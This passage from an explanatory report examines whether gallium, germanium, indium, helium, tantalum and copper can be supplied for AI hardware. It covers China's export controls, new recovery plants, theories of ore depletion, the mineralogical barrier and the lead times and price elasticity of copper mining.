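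Not all the dissolved gallium is worth recovering. Frenzel's own estimate of the supply potential allows for costs and includes gallium from zinc ore and coal. The estimate is between 2,900 and 10,400 tons a year, with 95 percent probability, according to *Annual Production of Gallium und Germanium could be much higher* (2016), a press release from HZDR, the German research center where he worked. The lower figure was almost seven times the 2014 world output of 440 tons. Gallium output has since doubled, so 2,900 tons is now a little over three times output. But alumina output has also grown by more than a third since 2014, which should have raised the supply potential.

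*On the current and future availability of gallium* (Frenzel, Ketris et al., 2016) extended past growth trends and found that the world would not use up the minimum supply potential before 2050. That now looks optimistic, because S&P Global expects gallium demand to grow about 12 percent a year until 2030, according to 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. If output kept growing at that pace, it would reach 2,900 tons around 2035. After that, refineries could still recover gallium from poorer ore, at a higher cost.

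Frenzel and his colleagues concluded that the chief limit on gallium output was installed recovery capacity, not bauxite supply, and the newer figures support them. S&P Global's estimates imply that countries outside China need about 700 tons of gallium a year. Their refineries already dissolve almost six times that much but recover about nine tons.

Recovery units are scarce partly because the market is so small. The only operating US alumina refinery made about 710,000 tons of alumina in 2025. By the same arithmetic, its ore would release about 50 tons of gallium, while American manufacturers reported using 19 tons. A single recovery unit could therefore oversupply the national market and make the price of its gallium collapse. Frenzel adds that smelters and refineries prefer to invest in their main product, which earns far more.

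### Germanium and indium

Nobody has reliable figures for world germanium output, because most producers don't publish theirs. HZDR puts output at 165 tons in 2014 and the supply potential at 1,200 to 4,300 tons. New recovery equipment could therefore raise germanium output several times, as with gallium. But Frenzel found that the supply potential from zinc ore was already close to all the germanium in the ore. A further rise in the germanium price would add little to that potential, while a higher gallium price would still make more bauxite worth treating.

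Indium, another by-product of zinc, has less room to grow. *Quantifying the relative availability of high-tech by-product metals* (Frenzel, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2017) put its supply potential at about three times primary output, compared with about ten times for gallium and germanium. The paper also found that producers were using up indium's potential fastest.

AI has already pushed up the price of indium phosphide wafers. A 150-millimeter wafer used to cost 8,000 yuan (about $1,170) but cost 18,000 to 28,000 yuan in June 2026, according to 中国基金报's *价格飙升 三种小金属被AI算力逼到“断货* (2026). The paper links the increase to indium's low supply elasticity, but a wafer contains only about 45 grams of indium, worth roughly $30. The shortage is more likely in finished wafers, which few companies can make. Liu (2026) reported in *GaAs and InP price hikes hit Taiwan supply chain* that Taiwanese firms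 adding the laser layers to such wafers were raising their prices again in July. The firms warned that their output for the rest of the year depended on restricted materials.

### China's controls and the split in prices

China began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023, well before its rare-earth controls. In December 2024, it banned exports of both to the United States, after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip technology.

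Even with that ban suspended, American buyers still need licenses, and China still bans exports to US military users. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, describing the latest extension of the suspension as "not an elimination of China's export-control regime." The broader trade truce expires on January 10.

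The suspension had brought little relief by May 2026, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. China's exports of unprocessed gallium fell 94 percent in 2025 and had not recovered. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it generally got permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had not received one for the United States. China's exports of germanium metal also fell, from 36.7 tons in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tons in the same months of 2025.

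Hart and Funaiole consider several explanations, including a backlog of applications and a wish to keep bargaining power. A backlog becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the delay lasts. China may also want to help its own makers of gallium nitride chips, who can buy the metal at a fraction of the foreign price.

The 2023 gallium prices in the table come from Fastmarkets' *China grants gallium, germanium export licences; hafnium prices stable; indium fundamentals weak*, and the 2026 prices come from Argus Media's *Argus Non-Ferrous Markets* (2026). The 2026 prices inside China were converted from yuan.

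| Metal | Date | Inside China, dollars per kilogram | Outside China, dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | June 30, 2023 | – | 250–265 |
| Gallium | September and October 2023 | 277–292 | 400–450 |
| Gallium | May 12, 2026 | 310–320 | 2,300–2,500 |
| Germanium | 2023 average | – | 1,392 |
| Germanium | May 12, 2026 | 2,200–3,000 | 10,300–11,000 |
| Indium | May 12, 2026 | 660–675 | 695–720 |

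Gallium cost more than seven times as much outside China as inside it. A worldwide shortage would have raised both prices. Indium cost nearly the same everywhere, and China's February 2025 controls covered indium phosphide but not indium metal. The price gap for germanium might be even wider without individual investors, whose trading on a new electronic exchange caused some of the recent price rise inside China. By September, gallium and germanium prices outside China were nine to ten times their level when the controls began.

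American manufacturers have so far been able to get enough gallium. They used 19 tons in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and US imports more than doubled to 25 tons. Most of the imports came from countries that recycle waste from chip factories but produce little or no new gallium. That waste ultimately depends on Chinese metal, so recycling can stretch the Chinese supply but can't replace it. One American company says some Chinese suppliers have also exported gallium under false labels.

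*China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* reported a USGS estimate that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the US economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in the semiconductor industry. The United States imported only about $80 million worth of gallium metal, germanium metal and germanium dioxide in 2025. The loss would come from products that companies could not make without these materials.

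### New recovery plants

S&P Global expects plants outside China to be able to produce about 20 tons of gallium a year by the end of 2026, 678 tons less than demand there. Recycling, stocks and Chinese shipments have to fill the gap. For germanium, it expects output to be 31 tons, which is 177 tons less than demand.

Eight announced gallium projects outside China could together produce 386 tons a year by 2030. The largest, at an Alcoa alumina refinery in Western Australia, would produce 100 tons a year and is backed by the American, Australian and Japanese governments. The Greek company Metlen plans to make 50 tons a year by 2028 and has produced its first five kilograms, according to Metalnomist, a trade blog. Korea Zinc plans to start recovering gallium and germanium in South Korea in 2028, at about 15 and 10 tons a year respectively. The US Department of War is paying $29.9 million toward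 a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will extract gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

Hart and Funaiole expect that no plant funded by the US government will reach full capacity before mid-2027. Reuters calculates that even if all eight projects succeed, countries outside China will still need Chinese gallium to meet about 65 percent of their demand in 2030. New germanium refineries in Canada, South Korea and the United States could raise capacity outside China to 126 tons by 2030, about 48 percent of demand outside China.

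These plants would capture less than a tenth of the gallium that refineries outside China dissolve, so there is enough gallium for many more plants. China's reported capacity rose from 1,000 tons a year in 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), to 1,600 tons in 2025. Some of the increase may come from better data, but capacity can grow quickly because adding a gallium unit to an existing refinery is a much smaller job than opening a mine.

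The same Chinese capacity makes new plants a risky investment. China produced 900 tons in 2025, so its idle plants could make another 700, almost twice the planned output of all eight projects. If China relaxed its licensing, the price outside China could fall toward the roughly $310 that Chinese buyers pay. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped producing primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, as Chinese output pushed competitors out of the market. A new producer would probably need a long-term contract or a guaranteed price, like those that American and Japanese buyers have given rare-earth companies.

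### Substitutes for gallium, germanium and indium

Silicon transistors can replace gallium nitride ones for most purposes in a data center, and designers used them for decades. But they waste more electricity and need bulkier parts around them. If replacing gallium nitride with silicon lowered efficiency by one percentage point, a one-gigawatt data center would lose about ten more megawatts as heat, which it would also have to remove. Silicon carbide is another option, especially at high voltages.

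Gallium arsenide lasers are harder to replace. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide at some wavelengths, but this shifts demand to indium, whose output has less room to grow. Copper cables don't need lasers, but they reach only a few meters at the speeds of AI networks.

Manufacturers can make optical fiber without germanium by leaving the core as pure silica and adding fluorine to the surrounding glass, which has a similar effect on the light. They already sell this fiber for undersea cables. It loses less light than ordinary fiber but costs more to make, and factories would need time to convert.

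Infrared cameras are another large use of germanium, and their makers could free up some of it by switching to chalcogenide glasses, which are based on sulfur, selenium or tellurium. But Jessica DeGroote Nelson of the lens maker Edmund Optics told Reuters that no material is a one-to-one substitute and that switching means redesigning the product.

### Helium

Helium collects underground in some natural gas fields. When a plant cools the gas to about −162°C to liquefy it for shipping, the helium stays gaseous and becomes easy to separate. A plant that doesn't capture it loses it to the air. If the gas plant stops, its helium output stops too. A few companies are now developing deposits that contain helium without natural gas, so helium is not always a by-product of gas production.

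Chip factories use helium largely because it conducts heat well. In an etching machine, the gas flows through a narrow gap behind the wafer and carries heat away, which keeps the wafer's temperature even across its surface. Factories also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Fiber makers use helium to cool glass as they draw it into a thread.

The world produced about 190 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). The United States produced 81 million and Qatar 63 million. Russia produced 18 million, but the United States and the European Union ban imports of Russian helium.

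The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, put Qatar's third of the world's helium supply at risk. Ships carrying Qatari helium must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, next to Iran, and Iranian strikes hit targets across the region. Each month without Qatari helium would remove about five million cubic meters, or almost 3 percent of a year's world output. Qatar's exports had also been disrupted in June 2017, when neighboring countries closed their borders with Qatar and it shut both its helium plants for a few weeks.

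Buyers can't easily stockpile helium to prepare for such an interruption. Helium travels as a liquid at −269°C in insulated containers, and after about six weeks it warms up and starts to escape. Long-term storage requires an underground cavern. Texas has three storage sites, including a cavern that opened in Beaumont in 2025, but most countries with chip factories have none.

Chipmakers would probably still get most of the helium they need in a shortage. Fiber optics, semiconductors and controlled atmospheres together account for 17 percent of American helium use, the same share as balloons and airships. The base price in 2025 was only about $12 per cubic meter, so a chip factory could outbid many other users. It can also capture and reuse the gas, which is becoming more common. Argon or nitrogen can replace helium where a process needs only an unreactive gas. Neither works well for cooling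 wafers, since helium conducts heat more than eight times as well as argon. Hydrogen conducts heat even better than helium but is flammable.

### Tantalum

Tantalum's market is also small and easily disrupted, though the metal is not mainly a by-product. Electronics firms use it in capacitors that keep the voltage near a chip steady. The Rubaya mining area in eastern Congo supplies about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Heavy rain caused a landslide there in January 2026 that collapsed several mines, and another landslide followed in March. The price of tantalum concentrate rose from $80 to $257.50 per pound, then fell to between $190 and $225 by mid-May.

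The landslides probably explain more of the price rise than AI does. 中国基金报 attributes the rise partly to AI, reporting that an AI server uses more than ten times as many tantalum capacitors as an ordinary one, but an ordinary server contains only 0.3 grams of tantalum. If an AI server contains ten times as much by weight, the 1.25 million servers needed for 10 million accelerators would take about four tons, out of a world output of roughly 2,000. At May's price of $800 to $850 per kilogram, the tantalum in each server would cost less than $3. Server makers can easily pay that, but they still need finished capacitors, and the capacitor maker Kemet has raised its prices three times since June 2025. Ceramic capacitors can replace tantalum ones in many designs, but many types lose much of their capacitance when a voltage is applied, so a board may need more of them.

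## Is there enough in the ground?

There is enough for AI hardware alone. By the earlier estimates, a thousand one-gigawatt data centers would take 27 million tons of copper, under 3 percent of the world's reserves, and about 500 tons of gold, under 1 percent of reserves. Depletion would matter more if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, because power grids, vehicles and factories use far more metal than computers do.

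### Two views of depletion

Tilton (2019), in *Our mental models of mineral depletion*, contrasts two views of depletion. On the fixed-stock view, the Earth holds a limited amount of each mineral and people use some every year, so it must eventually run out. On the rising-cost view, which economists call the opportunity cost paradigm, availability depends on how much society has to give up to get another ton. Costs rise as miners turn to poorer or deeper ore, and fall with new technology and discoveries. If costs rise overall, buyers use less or switch to other materials long before miners reach the last ton.

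Estimates of how long a fixed stock will last depend heavily on both what counts as the stock and how fast output grows. Tilton writes that at constant output, copper reserves would last about 40 years, copper resources a little over 300 years, and all the copper in the Earth's crust 84 million years. If output rose by 2 percent a year, the copper in the crust would last only 723 years. At 40 percent a year, roughly the pace of the polysilicon booms, it would last about 52. No industry could grow that fast for so long, but sustained exponential growth would use up even an enormous stock far sooner than constant output would.

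The two views also differ on how much warning people would get. If the stock simply ran out, supply could look normal until shortly before the end, whereas if costs rose first, higher prices would give companies years to explore, recycle and find substitutes.

### The evidence for each view

Individual mines and mining districts do run out. Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, pointed to the tin mines of Cornwall and to the Witwatersrand in South Africa, then the world's richest gold district, where he expected the main phase of mining to end by 2000. South Africa mined about 1,000 tons of gold in 1970 and only 90 tons in 2025. Skinner argued that countries go through the same cycle, exporting metals while their ore is rich and importing them later, and that the world would reach its limits during the 21st century.

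Ore grades have also fallen. Ore at the average copper mine contained roughly 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Australian gold ore contained 37 grams of gold per ton in 1859 and now contains about 2, according to *Producing metals from common rocks* (Palacios, Abadias and colleagues, 2019).

But falling grades don't prove that the good ore is gone, because bigger trucks and better chemical processes have let companies profitably mine poor ore they would once have left in the ground. World gold output has more than doubled since 1970 despite South Africa's decline, and copper reserves have grown 3.5-fold. In 1970, geologists estimated that the world had 1.6 billion tons of copper, identified and undiscovered. USGS now estimates 5 billion, not counting what miners have already extracted.

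Prices are better evidence than ore grades, because they reflect both depletion and the technology that offsets it. Tilton reviews studies of long-run, inflation-adjusted prices and finds a downward trend for some minerals, including aluminum and nickel, and no significant trend for most. No mineral shows a significant upward trend. He says that wars, embargoes and surges in demand have caused many past shortages, but that it is hard to find one caused by depletion.

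Tilton prefers the rising-cost view, partly because using a metal doesn't destroy it. He also lists its weaknesses. Prices leave out pollution that mining companies don't pay for, and past trends may not continue. Markets can't reliably predict a shortage decades away. Costs could also rise sharply for by-products such as indium, and for any other metal that now comes from a cheap but limited source.

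### How falling grades raise costs

If the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much ore for each ton of copper. Mining and milling costs per ton of copper are therefore roughly inversely proportional to the grade. Smelting costs hardly change, because the mill produces a concentrate with about 30 percent copper whether the ore was rich or poor.

In Skinner's figures from the 1970s, mining and milling ore with 0.7 percent copper took about 77 gigajoules of energy per ton of copper, and smelting and refining took another 47. At 0.1 percent, mining and milling would take seven times as much energy, but the total would rise less than fivefold because smelting and refining would take the same amount as before.

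Damon Binder (2026) modeled how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow, and used the one-over-grade rule to estimate copper costs in a much larger economy. He assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need another 800 million tons. He uses studies of known deposits to estimate the grade of the poorest ore that miners would have to use for each size of economy.

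The table compares his results with today's ore. The amounts of new copper follow from his assumption, and the last column is calculated from Skinner's energy figures.

| Size of the economy | New copper, millions of tons | Grade of the poorest ore | Cost of mining and milling | Energy including smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2 |
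| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The studies Binder cites broadly support the cost rule, which falls between their two results. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that the total energy needed to produce a metal rises more slowly than the inverse of the ore grade. By their formula, a fall in grade from 0.5 to 0.15 percent would roughly double the energy. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) looked only at mining and milling and found a steeper rise, because poor ore often needs finer grinding.

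The ore grades are less certain. One of Binder's main sources, a 2008 study by Gerst, covers 1,778 million tons of mineable copper. That is enough for an economy twice as large, but the estimates for economies 5 and 10 times as large involve far more copper than that.

The ground may not hold enough copper for the largest economy. Binder puts identified resources at 2.1 billion tons, but in the USGS assessment this figure includes 600 million tons that miners had already extracted by 2015. About 4.8 billion tons are now left, including deposits that nobody has found yet. An economy five times as large would use two-thirds of that, and one ten times as large would need 1.5 times as much as there is. Binder says that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at this point.

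However, his assumption about copper in use may be too pessimistic. The copper industry estimates that only about two-thirds of the copper mined since 1900 is still in use. If so, an economy ten times as large would need about 4.8 billion tons of new copper, which is nearly all that is left.

Binder's estimates also leave out new technology and substitution. Since 1900, copper grades have fallen by a factor of four without a clear long-run rise in price, so mining must have improved by about 1 percent a year to offset the decline. At that pace, offsetting a further fall to a grade of 0.15 percent would take about 110 years. A rapid expansion would leave much less time, so these improvements would fall behind unless AI sped them up too.

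Substitution could work faster. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminum. Transformers and motors with aluminum windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which is acceptable in many places. A lasting rise in the copper price would push builders toward aluminum and leave more copper for uses where space is tight, such as the wiring inside a server.

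Data center owners could also afford much more expensive copper. At the 2025 price of about $9,700 per ton, the copper in a one-gigawatt data center costs around $260 million. If the price rose to 3.3 times that level, the copper would cost about $600 million more, which is less than 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center full of AI servers.

### The mineralogical barrier

Skinner expected costs to jump at some point instead of rising smoothly. Atoms of a scarce metal can replace similar atoms in common minerals. For example, lead makes up about 0.001 percent of the crust, and some ordinary rocks contain about 0.02 percent lead without any lead mineral, because the lead atoms replace potassium in mica and feldspar. As a rule of thumb, most metals begin to form their own minerals at around 0.1 percent.

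This matters because a mill can only separate grains. It grinds the ore and collects the grains of copper mineral, usually by making them stick to air bubbles. If the copper atoms are scattered through a silicate such as mica, every grain contains a little copper and grinding doesn't help. A plant would have to break down the whole mineral chemically, which takes more energy. Skinner called this jump in energy the mineralogical barrier.

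Gallium is an extreme case. It is twice as abundant as lead, but its atoms replace aluminum in other minerals so easily that gallium minerals are among the rarest. Companies can still recover it cheaply because alumina refineries already dissolve the bauxite that contains it.

The table gives Skinner's estimates of the energy needed to produce a ton of copper from common rock and from sulfide ore, in which copper forms its own minerals with sulfur. The estimates are partly hypothetical, because common rock doesn't reach 0.7 percent copper and sulfide ore rarely falls below 0.1 percent.

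| Copper grade | Sulfide ore, gigajoules | Common rock, gigajoules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 123 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 585 | 5,700 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 | 56,000 |

Binder puts the jump in energy at 100 to 1,000 times, and others repeat this range, for example in the newsletter article *the mineralogical barrier in space*. Skinner's own figures imply a smaller jump at the barrier itself. Extracting copper from common rock with 0.01 percent copper would take almost 100 times as much energy as extracting it from the poorest sulfide ore, which has 0.1 percent. Average rock has about 0.006 percent, which raises the factor to about 160. The higher estimates fit better if the starting point is today's 0.5 percent ore, since extracting copper from average rock would take about 600 times as much energy as extracting it from that ore.

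The chemistry behind the barrier is well established, but its height is uncertain. No company produces copper from mica, so Skinner started from an estimate for extracting aluminum from clay. He assumed that treating a ton of mica would take as much energy as treating a ton of clay, although the clay was 15.9 percent aluminum and the mica only 0.3 percent copper. He considered the result optimistic. A process designed to dissolve only the copper might do better, but nobody has had a reason to develop one.

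Later studies used computer models of processing plants. Palacios and colleagues simulated producing gold from a hypothetical crust with no ore deposits left, and Palacios, Abadias and colleagues (2019) did the same for copper in *The energy needed to concentrate minerals from common rocks*. The gold study compares its results with published figures for grinding and flotation, which are steps in ordinary gold plants, so it tests the effect of a very low grade more than the energy needed to break down silicates.

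It is also unclear how soon miners would reach the barrier. Skinner estimated that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of a scarce metal in the crust is in ore minerals. Given Tilton's figure for all the copper in the crust, ore minerals would hold 16 to 160 billion tons of copper, or 3 to 30 times the USGS estimate of remaining resources. Much of it would be too deep to mine, though, and Skinner expected deposits to become less common below the top few kilometers.

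### Silicon, aluminum and iron

Abundant elements have no such barrier, because they form their own minerals in ordinary rock. The table compares typical ore with the average crust. The crustal shares of the first three elements come from Skinner, and the silicon ore is pure quartz.

| Element | Grams per ton of average crust | Grams per ton of ore | Ore is richer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
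| Silicon | 272,000 | 470,000 | 1.7 |
| Aluminum | 80,000 | 260,000 | 3 |
| Iron | 58,000 | 300,000–650,000 | 5–11 |
| Copper | 60 | 5,000 | 80 |
| Gold | 0.004 | 1–2 | 250–500 |

If the best iron ore ran out, miners could use ore with about half as much iron. Binder estimates that iron would cost at most 1.4 times as much to mine even if the world extracted it ten times as fast.

Bauxite is less common than clay, but companies could make aluminum from clay if they had to. In the estimate Skinner used, turning clay into alumina takes about 100 gigajoules per ton of aluminum. The electrolysis that turns alumina into metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per ton, which requires about 166 gigajoules of fuel at a power plant. So even if making alumina from bauxite took no energy, switching to clay would raise the total energy needed by only about 60 percent. That limits how expensive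 copper can become in the many uses where aluminum can replace it.

### Gold from common rock

A reader of Binder's analysis objected that getting today's gold and silver output from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Common rock contains 0.004 grams of gold per ton, so producing the 3,300 tons that USGS counts for 2025 would require 825 billion tons of rock, even if no gold were lost.

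Crushed stone sells for $18.50 per ton in the United States. At that price, 825 billion tons of rock alone would cost about $15 trillion, or an eighth of the world economy of roughly $120 trillion. But crushed stone is far too coarse for gold recovery. Gold mines spend about $57 per gram and get a gram or two from each ton of ore, which works out to roughly $57 to $115 per ton. At that rate, mining and processing the 825 billion tons would cost $47 trillion to $95 trillion. If the plants missed half of the gold, the same output would cost twice as much and could easily exceed the world economy. By Skinner's figures for mining and milling a ton of rock, the work would also take about two-fifths of the energy the world uses.

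At about 0.07 grams of silver per ton, the same 825 billion tons of rock would contain more than twice the 26,000 tons of silver that mines produced in 2025, so silver would not require more rock. Extracting it could be harder, because much of the silver in ordinary rock is probably scattered through other minerals. Gold is an exception to Skinner's rule of thumb. Few minerals can absorb it, so it often forms separate grains at concentrations far below 0.1 percent.

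The reader's estimate is therefore roughly right, but it doesn't show that electronics would run out of gold. Gold from common rock would cost $14,000 to $29,000 per gram, at least a hundred times the recent price. Hardly anyone would buy new gold for jewelry or investment at that price, so output would collapse instead of consuming the economy. The gold already above ground would cover centuries of electronics use, and its owners would have a strong reason to sell. Even then, the 0.04 grams in an A100 would cost only about $600 to $1,100 at the common-rock price.

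### Seabed nodules

Lumps of manganese and iron oxides called nodules, which also contain copper, nickel and cobalt, cover large parts of the deep ocean floor. The best-known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, holds an estimated 21 billion tons of nodules, with 230 million tons of copper, 270 million tons of nickel and 50 million tons of cobalt. That is about twice the nickel and more than four times the cobalt in the world's reserves on land.

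The zone's copper would add only ten years of mining at the present rate, or about 3 percent of what Binder's largest economy would need. The nodules are about 1.1 percent copper, twice as rich as today's average ore, but the copper is scattered through the manganese oxides. Skinner assumed that extracting it would take about as much energy as extracting copper from silicate rock of the same grade. By his figures, that is about 560 gigajoules per ton, nearly the same as for the poorest sulfide ore. He thought nodules might be an intermediate source between ordinary ore and common rock, and that most scarce metals had no such source. Sales of nickel, cobalt and manganese would help pay for the work.

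Nodules lie loose on the seabed, so collecting them requires no drilling or blasting. A vehicle would suck them up and send them through a pipe to a ship four to six kilometers above. As of 2025, nobody had done this commercially. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, had not finished its rules, and Binder considers this a bigger obstacle than the technology.

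## How long does it take to raise output?

A new copper mine takes about 17 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Construction takes just over two of those years, and most of the rest goes into drilling, studies, permits and raising money. Companies can add output sooner by expanding existing mines, so supply responds to a higher price within a few years, though weakly. Copper is a good test case because data centers and their power supply use large amounts of it.

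### The stages of a new mine

After discovering a copper deposit, a company drills holes, brings up cylinders of rock and measures the copper in them. Each hole helps predict the ore around it, so the company keeps drilling until it can estimate the deposit's size and grade. The average depth of copper drilling has increased by nearly 50 percent since 2010, to about 600 meters, according to S&P Global, a data company that tracks mining projects. After the drilling, engineers write a feasibility study, which compares the cost of building and running the mine with the expected price of copper.

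The company also needs permits. On federal land in the United States, it submits a detailed plan, and several agencies review the mine's likely effects on its surroundings. The government estimates that this review takes about four years, according to Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan's *Mine development times* (2024). Opponents can sue at several points. Once it has permits and money, the company builds the mine, mill, roads and power lines. Reaching full output often takes another year or more.

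The table shows the average length of each stage for copper mines, from S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026).

| Stage | Years | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration, studies and lawsuits | 12.2 | Physical, legal and financial |
| Decision to build | 2.6 | Legal and financial |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 | Physical |

The first stage includes both drilling and paperwork, so these figures don't show how fast a mine could open if permits and money came immediately. Individual cases suggest that it could open much faster. The Eagle mine in Michigan got its state permit one year after finishing its feasibility study. The Celestial mine in the Philippines took 12 years to reach production after its studies ended, because it changed owners several times and, according to S&P Global, those owners had trouble raising capital.

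In March 2026, the federal environmental review for a mine at the Resolution deposit in Arizona was approved, and an appeals court allowed a land transfer that the mine needs. The mine still needs state permits for water, air and waste. The ore is also a kilometer underground, so construction will take longer than usual.

### Why the averages differ

Published lead times for copper range from 16 to 24 years, mainly because analysts disagree about how to count mines that haven't opened. Leaving those mines out ignores the slowest projects, but including them means guessing when each will open. Bonakdarpour and his colleagues calculated lead times both ways, and assumed that unopened mines with no announced date would start in 2030.

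The table gives average lead times for mines of all metals. The figure for Laos comes from the International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper*, which summarizes the same study.

| Country | Opened mines only, years | Including unopened mines, years |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | – | 34 |
| United States | 13 | 29 |
| Canada | 16 | 27 |
| Australia | 15 | 20 |
| Laos | – | 10 |

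The United States looks faster than Canada and Australia in one column and slower in the other. Only three American mines had opened since 2002, none of them on federal land. The other ten in the sample were still waiting to open and would take about 34 years on average. The US National Mining Association, which wants faster permits, supported the study, but the gap between the two columns still shows that any single average can mislead.

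Lead times seem to be getting longer. Copper mines that opened in the late 2000s took 13 years on average, and those that opened in the early 2020s took 18. S&P Global found a similar rise for all metals and attributes it to longer exploration, longer permitting and longer waits for finance.

*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) makes a misleading comparison when it reports that lead times have nearly tripled since the 1990s. Manalo's 2026 update counts only mines discovered and opened since 1990. A mine in that sample that opened by 1999 can't have taken more than nine years, so the average for the 1990s has to be low.

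### Quicker ways to get more copper

Expanding an existing mine is usually the fastest way to add a lot of copper, because the owner already knows the ore and has roads, power and a mill. S&P Global expects expansions to provide 48 percent of the new supply from known copper projects. A US law passed in 2023 also lets some existing sites add capacity without a new federal review.

Mining companies now spend as much as 40 percent of their copper exploration budgets around existing mines. Exploring there gets results sooner but finds fewer new deposits to develop later. The large deposits found in the 2010s hold about 120 million tons of copper, less than a third of the amount in those found the decade before. More drilling may show that some of the recent finds are larger than currently estimated.

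Restarting a closed mine can also take only a year or two if the owner has maintained it. Glencore shut its Mutanda copper and cobalt mine in Congo in late 2019 and resumed limited production in 2021. But the number of closed mines with good ore left is limited, and many closed because of problems that a higher price doesn't fix, such as a dispute with the government.

Miners can also get copper from old waste rock that was once too poor to process. They trickle sulfuric acid through heaps of it to dissolve the copper, then recover the metal with an electric current. This needs no new pit or smelter, but it needs a lot of acid. The war in the Middle East disrupted the supply of sulfur, from which manufacturers make the acid, and China curbed its acid exports in May 2026. According to the IEA, acid then became the largest processing cost for some minerals, ahead of energy.

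A copper smelter takes roughly three years to build. Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company, began building a large one in Indonesia in October 2021 and finished in 2024, although a fire that October shut it down until 2025. Smelters are not currently the main constraint on copper output. Mines pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate, and S&P Global reports that these fees are at historic lows, which means smelters are competing for too little concentrate. Rare earths have the opposite problem outside China, where there are too few refineries.

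### How output responds to price

Measuring the price elasticity of supply is difficult because price and output affect each other. A strike at a large mine cuts output and raises the price, while a surge in demand raises both. Someone who compared price with output could wrongly conclude that high prices make companies mine less. Economists therefore look for price changes caused by changes in demand.

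Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022), in *Energy Transition Metals*, did this for copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium. For each metal, they used yearly data on its output, its price after inflation, and world economic activity, measured by the cost of shipping bulk cargo. They used a statistical model called a vector autoregression to predict each variable from the previous four years of all three. They then sorted the unpredicted changes, or shocks, into three types by which way each variable initially moved.

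| Type of shock | Economic activity | Output of the metal | Price of the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demand for all commodities | Up | Up | Up |
| More supply of this metal | Up | Up | Down |
| More demand for this metal only | Down | Up | Up |

They assumed that the last type of shock lowers economic activity because it makes the metal more expensive for everyone else. They also used historical events to sharpen the distinction. For example, they required the model to treat military demand during the Vietnam War as the main cause of copper's price rise in 1966. The elasticity is the change in output after the last type of shock, divided by the change in price.

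The next table shows how much output rises when such a shock raises the price by 10 percent.

| Metal | Data since | Rise in output in the same year | Rise in output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1879 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Nickel | 1900 | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Cobalt | 1925 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Lithium | 1955 | 12.5% | 20.1% |

In the first year, companies can only run existing mines harder and recycle more scrap. Over 20 years, they can find deposits, open mines and improve their methods. Lithium output can grow the most, partly because companies often pump lithium from underground in salty water, and these sites can open within seven years.

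The long-run estimate for copper is very uncertain. Its 20-year elasticity is 0.86 in the main model, but 0.31 when the data start in 1955 and 0.20 when world GDP replaces shipping costs as the measure of economic activity. Boer and his colleagues prefer the longer record because it covers more booms and busts. Their estimate for lithium also fell, from a 25.5 percent rise after 20 years in the 2021 version to 20.1 percent in the 2022 version.

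These differences matter a lot for large increases in output. If the elasticity stayed constant, doubling copper output within 20 years through price alone would require the price to rise by a factor of 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.86 and by a factor of 32 at 0.20. The second figure isn't realistic, because buyers would switch to other materials long before the price rose that much. Copper output also grows without a rise in the real price. It has grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since 1990, enough to double in 28 years.

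Recent prices give some support to the lower estimates. Boer and his colleagues modeled a rapid shift to clean energy in which copper use roughly doubles by 2040. In their main model, the price peaks at $8,107 per ton in 2020 dollars, or about $10,100 in 2025 dollars. The actual price passed $11,500 in December 2025, even though demand has grown more slowly than in that scenario. But a few months of high prices could have other causes, such as accidents at mines or stockpiling by traders.

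Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025) studied individual mines in *Estimating the price elasticity of critical mineral supply*, a note for the French central bank, using data on 318 mines in 43 countries from 2000 to 2019. They found that a 1 percent price rise caused by demand increases a mine's output by around 0.5 percent over the next five years, with estimates for different years ranging from 0.2 to 1 percent. The increase probably comes from existing mines, since five years is rarely enough to open a new one.

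The response was weaker at mines near armed conflicts and for minerals that come from few mines. The study also confirms that the output of a by-product metal depends more on the price of the mine's main metal than on its own price.

### Why investors hesitate

A mining company has to spend money many years before it earns any, and nobody can predict the copper price that far ahead. S&P Global assumes investors want a 15 percent yearly return. At that rate, a five-year delay halves the present value of a mine's future earnings. Even with no delays or unexpected costs, about 40 percent of the planned copper capacity would have returned less than 15 percent at the 2025 average price.

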